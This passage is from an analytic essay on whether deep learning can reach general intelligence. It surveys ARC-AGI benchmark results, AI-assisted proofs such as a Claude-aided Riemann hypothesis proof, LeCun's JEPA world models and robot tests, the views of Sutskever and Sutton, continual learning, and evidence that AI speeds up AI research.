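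### Three ARC-AGI tests in seven years

Chollet designed his puzzles to make such comparisons possible for models in general. In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the largest shape might turn red while the others disappear. The puzzles require very little knowledge of the world, and a solver can't get far by memorising the answers to old ones.

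ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a solution found by chance after thousands of moves scores very low. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says people can solve all of the games.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
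| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 5%, GPT-4o (2024) | 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025), same format but harder | Low single figures at release | 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 (at the March release) | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

The 62.7% score comes from the standard harness ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which included OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's prompt. The difference between those two scores therefore came from the software around the model. The earlier rise from 0.50% in March came with new models, including Claude Opus 5, which reached about 30% in July.

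The newer models probably got better at learning, but developers probably also widened the training data until it covered this kind of puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 had used the colour code of the ARC puzzles in its written reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention colours. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. But the puzzles in the hidden part of the test each have their own rule, so knowing the format isn't enough to solve them.

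Chollet conceded part of the point in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first test and he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. He didn't consider it AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

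The scores partly support both sides. Leading models began near zero on all three tests, on tasks that people could do, which is what Chollet would expect of systems that depend on preparation. But models took about five years to do well on the first test, about one year on the second and six months on the third, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what they can do. If models already on sale score near zero on the next new kind of test when it comes out, that will still fit Chollet's view, even if their successors master the test within weeks. He would find a high first score much harder to explain.

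### Proofs nobody had written before

Training data can't contain the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody has solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* traces 2026's results back to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

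OpenAI followed this on 6 October by releasing 722 manuscripts at once, which Understanding AI counts as 706 significant results. Many came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, so the total overstates how much anyone has established.

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size must be close to mathematicians' estimates.

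In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 54 hours over three days. According to Anthropic, one person talked to a coordinating copy of the model, which did almost no mathematics itself but wrote instructions for other copies. The copies produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* rightly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

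Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

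The checkers had to rule out two kinds of mistake, one of which was that the code might have proved something easier than the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard raised this general risk in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, although he was already 98% or 99% certain that the proof was right. The checkers found that the proof's statement was identical to the definition already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

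The other possible mistake was a bug in the checking software. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and Mint reports that two of them have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log showing that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

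A few additional checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). The proof extends to a related family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not to every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, still listed the problem as unsolved that day. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

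### How much Alpöge contributed

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not who thought of it. The main account of who contributed what is Alpöge's own note. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long extracts from it. Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

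In the one example Alpöge gives, the argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that the chain should have length √*X* for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge thinks this will astonish other mathematicians. His timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the proof also seems to have drawn on a rival's work.

IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Alpöge acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof. This makes it unlikely that he supplied every important step and Claude only wrote them out. But he is not a neutral witness, because he works for the company that sells Claude and published the day after it went public, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. Anthropic based its account of the August session on a study of the complete logs. A similar study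 for November would be much better evidence than a four-page note.

Other mathematicians disagree about the collaboration. Steven Strogatz of Cornell thought Alpöge clearly played a central part in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Brian Conrad of Stanford found it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal called the note messy and wanted a better explanation before publication, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*.

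Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, but *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) credits a team of mathematicians with shortening it.

Claude probably didn't get the proof from unpublished human work. The independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years and released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the same day. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says the draft takes a completely different approach. Masullo hadn't used AI, partly because he feared that a model would reuse his ideas without credit.

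How the proof bears on the interpolation argument depends on what counts as interpolation. Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of an older method by Stepanov, so a defender of the argument could say that Claude recombined known techniques. If interpolation includes combining known techniques to solve a 167-year-old problem, it is not much of a limit, and the second premise loses its force. If it doesn't include that, the first premise is false for Claude, provided that Alpöge has described Claude's share of the work accurately.

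Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that solving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If he was right, the proof should contain one or the other. According to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it offers new ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. A readable version should make that clearer, and may also show which ideas came from humans.

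Even then, mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because Lean can reject a bad argument without anyone reading it. A system can make a huge number of attempts and keep the few that work. Alpöge says his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Practitioners can expect new solutions sooner in fields such as chip design, where software can test a proposal, than in fields where it can only be tested on customers.

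### Whether today's systems are Marcus's hybrids

Lean is a symbolic system of the kind Marcus has recommended for years, so he could count the Riemann proof as support for his view. He already counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as support. In a post on X in May, Marcus (2026) called such systems "neurosymbolic hybrids" because they use code interpreters and harnesses made of symbolic code. He said his 2022 essay had argued only that scaling pure language models would not lead to AGI and that developers would have to include symbolic tools, and he thought later developments had proved him right.

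Defenders of deep learning can reply that a trained network still determines which program to write, when to run it and how to interpret the result. Code interpreters have existed for decades, but they do none of this on their own.

The even-number test partly supports both sides. If a language model is given examples in which 2 becomes 2, 4 becomes 4 and 12 becomes 12, it can write a one-line program that returns whatever number it receives. The program will handle 15 and every other number correctly. The interpreter guarantees that the rule applies to all of them, which is what Marcus wanted symbols for. But the network still had to infer the rule from the examples, and his 1997 networks got that step wrong.

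Marcus is right that leading developers no longer rely on language models alone. But his essay claimed more than his summary of it does. Deep learning doesn't look like "only a tiny part" of a system in which the network makes nearly all the decisions. His idea of a hybrid is also very broad. The essay suggests that a neural network that implements a stack, a standard programming structure, would confirm the need for symbols. If symbols inside the network count as well as tools outside it, almost any successful system would prove him right.

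A fairer test would set the criterion in advance and vary the model and the interpreter separately. Researchers could give a model new problems with and without an interpreter, using the same token limit, and then give the interpreter to a weaker model. If the stronger model solves unfamiliar problems by itself and the interpreter mainly saves time, the network is doing the extrapolating. If the model can solve familiar problems but fails on unfamiliar ones without the interpreter, the result would support Marcus's view.

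Some evidence already supports the first outcome. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, though many textbooks contain problems of the same kind. The ARC-AGI-3 results are more mixed, because better models and a better harness each raised the score substantially.

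If Marcus is right, scaling alone was insufficient, but the trained network would still be an essential part of the hybrid. The missing parts would also be easy to add, since anyone can install a code interpreter. People who want general intelligence would have more reason to worry if today's systems lack something that no existing tool can supply.

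## Whether intelligence can be learned from text and fixed weights

Critics have named three gaps in current methods. Yann LeCun thinks text carries too little information about the physical world. Ilya Sutskever thinks models need far more experience to learn than people do. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from their own experience. A model can't do that if its weights stay fixed after release.

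Closing one of these gaps would leave the other two open. A network trained on millions of hours of video might predict exactly how a glass falls and breaks, but it would have needed to see far more examples than any child does, and its weights would still stay fixed after training.

### A four-year-old's hundred terabytes

LeCun supports his claim with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) takes from an interview clip on X. He estimates that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, and that a token takes about three bytes to store. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second reaching the brain through the optic nerves:

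- text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
- sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to about 100 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The two megabytes a second is the least certain number. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives an older version of the calculation, in which each of 2 million nerve fibres carries ten bytes a second and the child has seen 50 times as much data as the largest model. LeCun's newer figure is equivalent to one byte a second per fibre. Other estimates of what the optic nerve carries are lower still, at about 1 to 10 megabits a second.

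| Assumed rate | Sight over four years | Compared with 60 to 90 terabytes of text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 megabytes a second (LeCun's older figure) | 1,150 terabytes | 13 to 19 times as much |
| 2 megabytes a second (his newer figure) | 115 terabytes | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |
| 10 megabits a second | 72 terabytes | About the same |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 terabytes | About a tenth |

Even with an exact figure, we would know little about how much the child learns. At LeCun's rate, an hour spent looking at a bedroom wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes, while three kilobytes of text can explain why the sky is blue, which people don't discover by looking at it. Much of text is predictable too. OpenAI's best base model reached a loss of 0.76 on the company's code, which means it couldn't predict about 1.1 of the 24 bits LeCun counts for each token. Ordinary prose is less predictable than code,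 but the comparison shows that stored bytes are a poor measure of information.

LeCun replies, according to Le, that this kind of training needs redundancy. He is partly right, because a network can learn to predict a hidden part of a scene only if the rest of the scene gives clues about it, and random noise gives none. A commenter in *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* also points out that the retina discards most of what reaches the eye before it gets to the optic nerve. LeCun counts only what is left. Both are reasons to think sight is a good source of training data, but neither shows that text lacks what sight teaches.

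A serious problem for the argument is that people blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes and still become generally intelligent. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so LeCun can still say that intelligence needs some contact with the world, but he can't base that on how much data comes through the eyes. Language seems to make up for part of the loss. Judy Kim and colleagues found in 2021 that blind and sighted adults gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure* similarly argues that models can get around many of the limits of language because they can read more than a person could in dozens of lifetimes.

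The leading models of 2026 train on images as well as text, so even if LeCun is right that text alone is insufficient, that would not be an objection to any model on sale. His more important claim is that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn from video.

### Predicting a representation instead of a pixel

LeCun explained this claim at a conference in July 2025, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that language is comparatively simple to predict because it has a limited number of words. He added that nobody can predict every detail of a video, and that a network trained to try doesn't learn much about how the world works.

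Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), depending on how a leaf moves. The guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never occurs. A network can use a lot of its capacity on thousands of such pixels without getting better at predicting where a ball will land.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used it to build a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, as follows:

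1. The software cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, called representations.
3. A predictor network estimates the representations of the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to shrink the difference.

Since the answers are representations, the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the path of the ball. But it could also give every clip the same list of numbers, which would make the predictor always right and the system useless. To prevent this collapse, training never adjusts the second encoder's weights directly. They slowly follow the first encoder's weights as a moving average.

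At this stage the network can't predict what an action will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video. The predictor, a transformer with about 300 million weights, takes the representation of the current frame and a proposed gripper movement, and predicts the representation of the next frame.

To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the desired result. It then tries 800 possible movements in the world model and keeps those whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. It repeats this ten times, sampling new movements similar to the best ones so far. The arm carries out the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

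LeCun also intends this search to address another weakness he sees in language models, that they use a fixed amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. Reasoning models use more computation by writing thousands of tokens before they answer. LeCun objects that people do most of their thinking with a mental model of the situation and need to write things down only for mathematics, or perhaps coding. Those are the two fields in which reasoning models have improved most, so his objection may help explain why progress elsewhere has been slower.

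### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, without giving it rewards or practice at the tasks. They compared it with Octo, an open model they had trained further to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
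| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 94%. Still, working in an unfamiliar laboratory after so little robot training is a good result.

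The system also needed a lot of help. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked, because the network has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so planning the 18 movements of a pick-and-place attempt took almost five minutes.

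Cosmos, an Nvidia world model that generates video, did worse. It took four minutes to plan each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. Because it was slow, it tried only 80 movements at a time where V-JEPA 2 tried 800, so the comparison doesn't show whether it did worse because its predictions were poorer or because they took longer to compute. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a separate study that supports LeCun on the first point. The study found that representations become useful for action when networks learn to predict rather than to reconstruct the picture.

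Robots can benefit from language models too. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots used a network that started from a model pretrained on images and text. LeCun's method therefore has to outperform systems like this one as well as Octo.

### Larger JEPA models and AMI Labs

LeCun's former laboratory at Meta has since scaled the method up. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on video from 12 kinds of robot. As compute increased, prediction error fell along a smooth curve, much as a language model's loss does, and planning improved. In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 operations solved tasks that involved handling objects. On a real robot arm, models with at least 2 billion weights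 kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often dropped it. The largest models could work from a single photograph of the final result, without photographs of the intermediate steps.

JEPA's 10^22 training operations are a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 that a leading language model may take, so nobody yet knows what JEPA could do at that larger scale. The data may run out before JEPA gets there. Zholus and colleagues collected 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 23 public datasets, which is less than a year of continuous recording.

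Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a proof by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about a variant called LeJEPA. In certain simple worlds, the network recovers the true variables behind its inputs, such as position and speed, up to a rotation. The variables have to follow a bell curve, and the training data has to cover the possibilities roughly evenly. When Klindt and colleagues simulated a robot arm whose joints moved through all their angles evenly, the network recovered about 95% of the variation in those angles. When the arm pursued a goal instead, the network never recovered more than half. Working robots mostly pursue goals, so the data they collect may be poor for learning how the world works.

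JEPA models also tend to predict an average outcome. Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* summarises a correction proposed by Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, using the example of a boat crossing a river. The model predicts where the boat will land if it steers left, but a hidden current carries it two metres further downstream. To estimate where the boat would have landed if it had steered right, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right. This works over short periods, when the effects of steering and current can be added together.

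AMI Labs has shown very little. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result in its own name when it raised its first funding, though LeCun and some of its engineers had published an image-and-language version of JEPA a few months earlier. This version matched the best models of about its size with almost three times fewer decoding operations. In September 2026, the head of the company's world-model work said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Its chief executive had warned from the start that it would begin with fundamental research, so the lack of a product isn't evidence against the idea.

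JEPA's encoders and predictors are transformers trained by gradient descent, so it is still deep learning. *Atlas* (2026), from the competitor World Labs, also describes a transformer, which generates images and 3D scenes and, the company claims, improves with more compute. LeCun expects language models to keep a role in future systems because they are extremely good at turning thoughts into language. If he is right, language models are insufficient for general intelligence but still usable as a component.

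### How much practice a person needs

LeCun's calculation is hard to reconcile with the complaint that models need too much experience. If a four-year-old has taken in as many bytes as a language model, children don't learn from less data. The complaint depends on measuring data in words rather than bytes. Frank (2023) estimates that a person hears at most about 60 million words by age five and 200 million by age 20. GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has processed about 75,000 times as many words as a 20-year-old has heard.

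The fair count depends on what the model is supposed to learn. A child's 60 million words come with sights, sounds and people who respond, so the child has more to learn from than the words alone. But this extra input can't explain why someone can learn an unfamiliar board game from a page of rules and a few attempts.

In his favourite example, LeCun says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while developers have millions of hours of recorded driving and still no self-driving cars (quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*).

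The end of that remark is out of date, because Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, studied 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on comparable roads. This is the company's own research, but they published the method and the comparison.

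The rest of the remark holds up. Transformer puts Waymo's total at over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Its reporter passed the driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised driving, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's software has therefore had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads as the reporter had, but its cars still sometimes drive in circles.

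JEPA hasn't closed this gap either. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, but it grasped a box in only one attempt out of four.

### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever thinks the one problem underlying all this is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said today's models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and create more.

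This would explain why a model can get excellent test results and still make silly mistakes in practical use. Sutskever gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one, then fixes the second but brings back the first. He suspects that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the tests.

Sutskever accepts that people seem to learn to see and move quickly because evolution did most of the training, since our ancestors needed both abilities for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, he argues, and people still learn them from much less practice than models need. The size of the genome supports his view. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, which is too little to store much experience but plenty for a good method of learning.

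He concludes from this that a better learning method exists, because people have one, and that finding it will take new ideas. He divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and now a return to research, "just with big computers".

The argument is stronger on the first point than on the second. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, but not that larger networks or more varied training will fail to achieve it. Since the interview, models have improved sharply at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which reward quick learning. Some of that improvement may come from the first student's kind of preparation. Sutskever declined to describe the method he has in mind, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge.

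Even if he is right, inefficient learning is less of a problem for a developer than for a person. A driver can't copy her brain to pass on what she has learned, but a developer can run the same weights in 10,000 cars. Spread across those cars, 200 million miles is only 20,000 miles each.

### Sutton's case for experience

Sutton's objection to language models is more basic. He told Patel in September 2025 that intelligence is about achieving goals, and that a system without a goal can't tell a better action from a worse one. Pretraining teaches a model what a person would say next, not what will happen next in the world, and the model's weights don't change if something unexpected happens after release. A squirrel learns from the results of its actions all its life, without anyone supplying the right answers.

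He expects systems that learn this way to overtake those that start from human writing. The best precedent is the game of Go. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on games between strong human players before having it practise against itself. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with no human games and beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

But a Go program can play millions of games on a computer, and the rules determine who won. Starting a business or treating a patient offers neither advantage. A good world model could provide some of the missing practice by letting a system test actions before taking them. Sutton's and LeCun's research programmes overlap here.

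Patel replied that imitation and experience are compatible. A model that has learned from human text can at least make sensible attempts, and reinforcement learning can then reward the ones that work. The researcher Andrej Karpathy added that animals don't start from nothing either, since a newborn zebra is soon running beside its mother. He sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Both replies convincingly defend pretraining as a starting point, but neither addresses Sutton's complaint about what happens after release.

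Induction Labs, a small company, recently claimed some support for a version of Sutton's idea. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the company trained a model on experience the model had found for itself, and that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of working at a computer's command line. This is the company's claim about one benchmark. A command line also gives quick and clear feedback, so working at one is more like playing Go than running a business.

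### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Developers could keep training a model as people use it, but a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights can show how learning something new overwrites something old. It predicts *a* × (first input) + *b* × (second input), and both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. Now it has to learn to give 3 for the inputs 1 and 0. Training raises *a* to 3 but never changes *b*, because the input to *b* is 0. The network then gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old one. The weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would satisfy both examples, and training would find them if it used both together. For a language model, that means mixing a good deal of the old data into each new round of training.

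In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a language model forgets when it is taught new facts. Its score on older questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they updated only the parts of a special memory layer that the new facts used most. This suggests that forgetting is a solvable engineering problem, at least for facts, though a job requires more than knowing facts.

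A network can also lose the ability to learn. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. Periodically resetting a few little-used units prevented this. The modified method was still a form of gradient descent, so the failure is in how developers usually train networks, not in deep learning itself.

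Companies also have commercial reasons to keep weights fixed. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. If one customer's corrections changed the weights for everyone, they could reveal that customer's secrets to others. And a hospital that has tested a model wants to keep using the version it tested.

### Notes instead of new weights

The usual reply is that notes saved by the harness can substitute for changing the weights. Fable 5.2's million-token prompt can hold about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read and is more than most new employees read in their first weeks.

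This works for many purposes. If a model keeps invoicing a French client in dollars, a one-line instruction in a file will stop it. The ARC-AGI-3 results also support the reply, since GPT-6 Astra did much better with a harness that managed its prompt. But those games are short, so the results don't show whether the same approach can match what employees learn over years.

Patel gave the best objection in a June 2025 essay. He described a saxophone teacher who lets a student make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake, and writes instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. The rule-based medical programs of the 1970s had a similar weakness.

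Notes can contain examples as well as instructions, and models are good at picking up patterns from examples. An editor who can't explain what she dislikes could save fifty drafts with her corrections. A company can test whether that works as well as a year of sitting next to her. It could give one copy of a model the saved corrections, fine-tune another on the same material, and see which produces drafts that she changes less.

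Developers also release new models every few months, which limits how long any gap in general knowledge lasts. The new models still lack knowledge that exists only inside one company, unless the company pays for its own training.

### Who needs the gaps closed

Most of this doesn't matter to the accounts department described earlier. Its work arrives as text and numbers, the developer has already paid for the inefficient training, and a page of notes can explain the department's peculiarities to the model. Sample efficiency matters more to a manufacturer trying to detect a defect it has seen only six times, or to anyone working in a language with few books.

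A company building robots needs systems that have knowledge of the physical world. A system that takes 16 seconds to plan a movement and drops one box in three is no use on a packing line. Waymo's self-driving cars show that enough data can make such systems usable, but Waymo had to concentrate on driving for many years. A home robot would face thousands of tasks, and few companies could afford to collect that much data for each.

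People who want an assistant that works like an employee have the most to gain from continual learning. Suppose a manager spends 20 minutes a week correcting the same kind of misjudgment because she can't quite explain it in a written note. Over a year, that adds up to about 17 hours. A new employee would probably have stopped making the mistake by the second month. The manager may still prefer the assistant if it is cheap enough, but she can't give it work that depends on what people learn on the job.

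Sample efficiency is central to Chollet's definition of general intelligence, while robots matter only under definitions that include physical work. Fixed weights could be an obstacle even under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because a 90th-percentile professional has usually spent years learning things nobody wrote down.

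## Whether today's systems could find the method that replaces them

A model that can't learn on the job might still help researchers invent one that can, just as a workshop can use an old lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate one. Deep learning in its present form would then be insufficient for general intelligence, but it would have been a stage on the way, even if its only contribution was to help researchers find the new method much sooner.

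Today's systems could find a method that replaces them only if a better method exists and they can speed up the search for it by enough to matter. The first condition is easier to accept. People learn from far less practice than networks need, so a better way of learning exists at least in brains, though nobody knows whether computers could run it at a reasonable price. The speed-up is harder to judge, because AI could make some parts of the search much faster and leave others as slow as before.

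### A list of a thousand ideas

Suppose researchers have a list of 1,000 untested ideas for a new learning method, only one of which works, and they can test 50 a year. On average, they would find it after about ten years. If AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments eight times as fast, the average would fall to about 15 months. The researchers would also need eight times as much computing each year, unless the agents found tests that needed less of it.

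If the right idea isn't on the list, faster testing won't find it. The researchers will finish the list in two and a half years instead of 20, which helps, but then somebody has to think of a new idea.

Today's systems would also have to recognise the right idea when they test it. Researchers knew how to train multi-layer networks from 1986, but those networks didn't beat the best image-recognition systems until 2012. In 2005, an agent that kept only ideas that beat the best existing software would probably have discarded neural networks.

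On the other hand, software can test a learning method, at least roughly. An agent can train a small network overnight and measure its loss, or count how many attempts the network needs to learn an unfamiliar game. But such tests are less decisive than Lean's check of a proof, because a quick test on a small network may not show what will matter in a large one.

### Small improvements and new methods

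Most past progress didn't require a successor to deep learning. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with about a third as much compute each year. They attribute this mostly to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Compute per dollar also grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the three gives the growth in "effective compute":

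1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two years' worth, so the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from 3-fold to 9-fold and the total yearly gain in effective compute to about 34-fold. Models would get better and cheaper much faster, which is what practitioners want. But more effective compute wouldn't by itself let a model keep learning after release.

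The line between improving a method and replacing it isn't sharp. OpenAI got a large jump in ability from nearly the same base model when it trained o1 to reason with reinforcement learning. Several more changes of that size might produce a system that satisfies people who rejected language models, without a clear point at which the old method ended. Genewein and colleagues treat paradigm shifts and recursive improvement (AI that speeds up AI research) as separate pathways to more capable AI, but they think both could happen at once.

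### Could a flawed method invent a better one?

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the counter-argument that current architectures may be unable to invent their successors. The weakness that makes a method insufficient could also make it bad at research.

Some weaknesses of today's systems would hinder the search for a replacement more than others. If LeCun is right that language models don't understand the physical world, that is a serious problem for a robot but perhaps a small one for a model that designs training methods, because that work is mostly mathematics, code and measurements. Having weights that stay fixed after training would do more harm, because a researcher learns over months which results to trust and doesn't write much of it down. Poor generalisation would probably do the most harm, since a really new learning method is unlike anything in the training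 data.

Today's systems might also fail to find the successor if it depends on a concept that nobody has formed yet. A network trained on human writing learns the concepts people already have and can combine them in new ways, but no combination of them may be enough to produce the missing one.

Researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before 2017 and asking it to improve on the translation networks of the time. If it came up with something like the transformer, it would have found the most important architecture of the following decade. But it might not have formed a new concept, since researchers had used attention in translation since 2014 and the transformer's main innovation was to remove most of the other machinery. The test might instead show that a breakthrough can come from rearranging known parts, in which case an inability to form new concepts would matter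 less.

The counter-argument also applies mainly to systems that work alone. Machinists used lathes to build better lathes. Similarly, if people supply the concepts and models do most of the remaining work, a model that could never invent a new method by itself might still help people invent one years sooner.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the study's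 staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees.

In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to trust METR on many points. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

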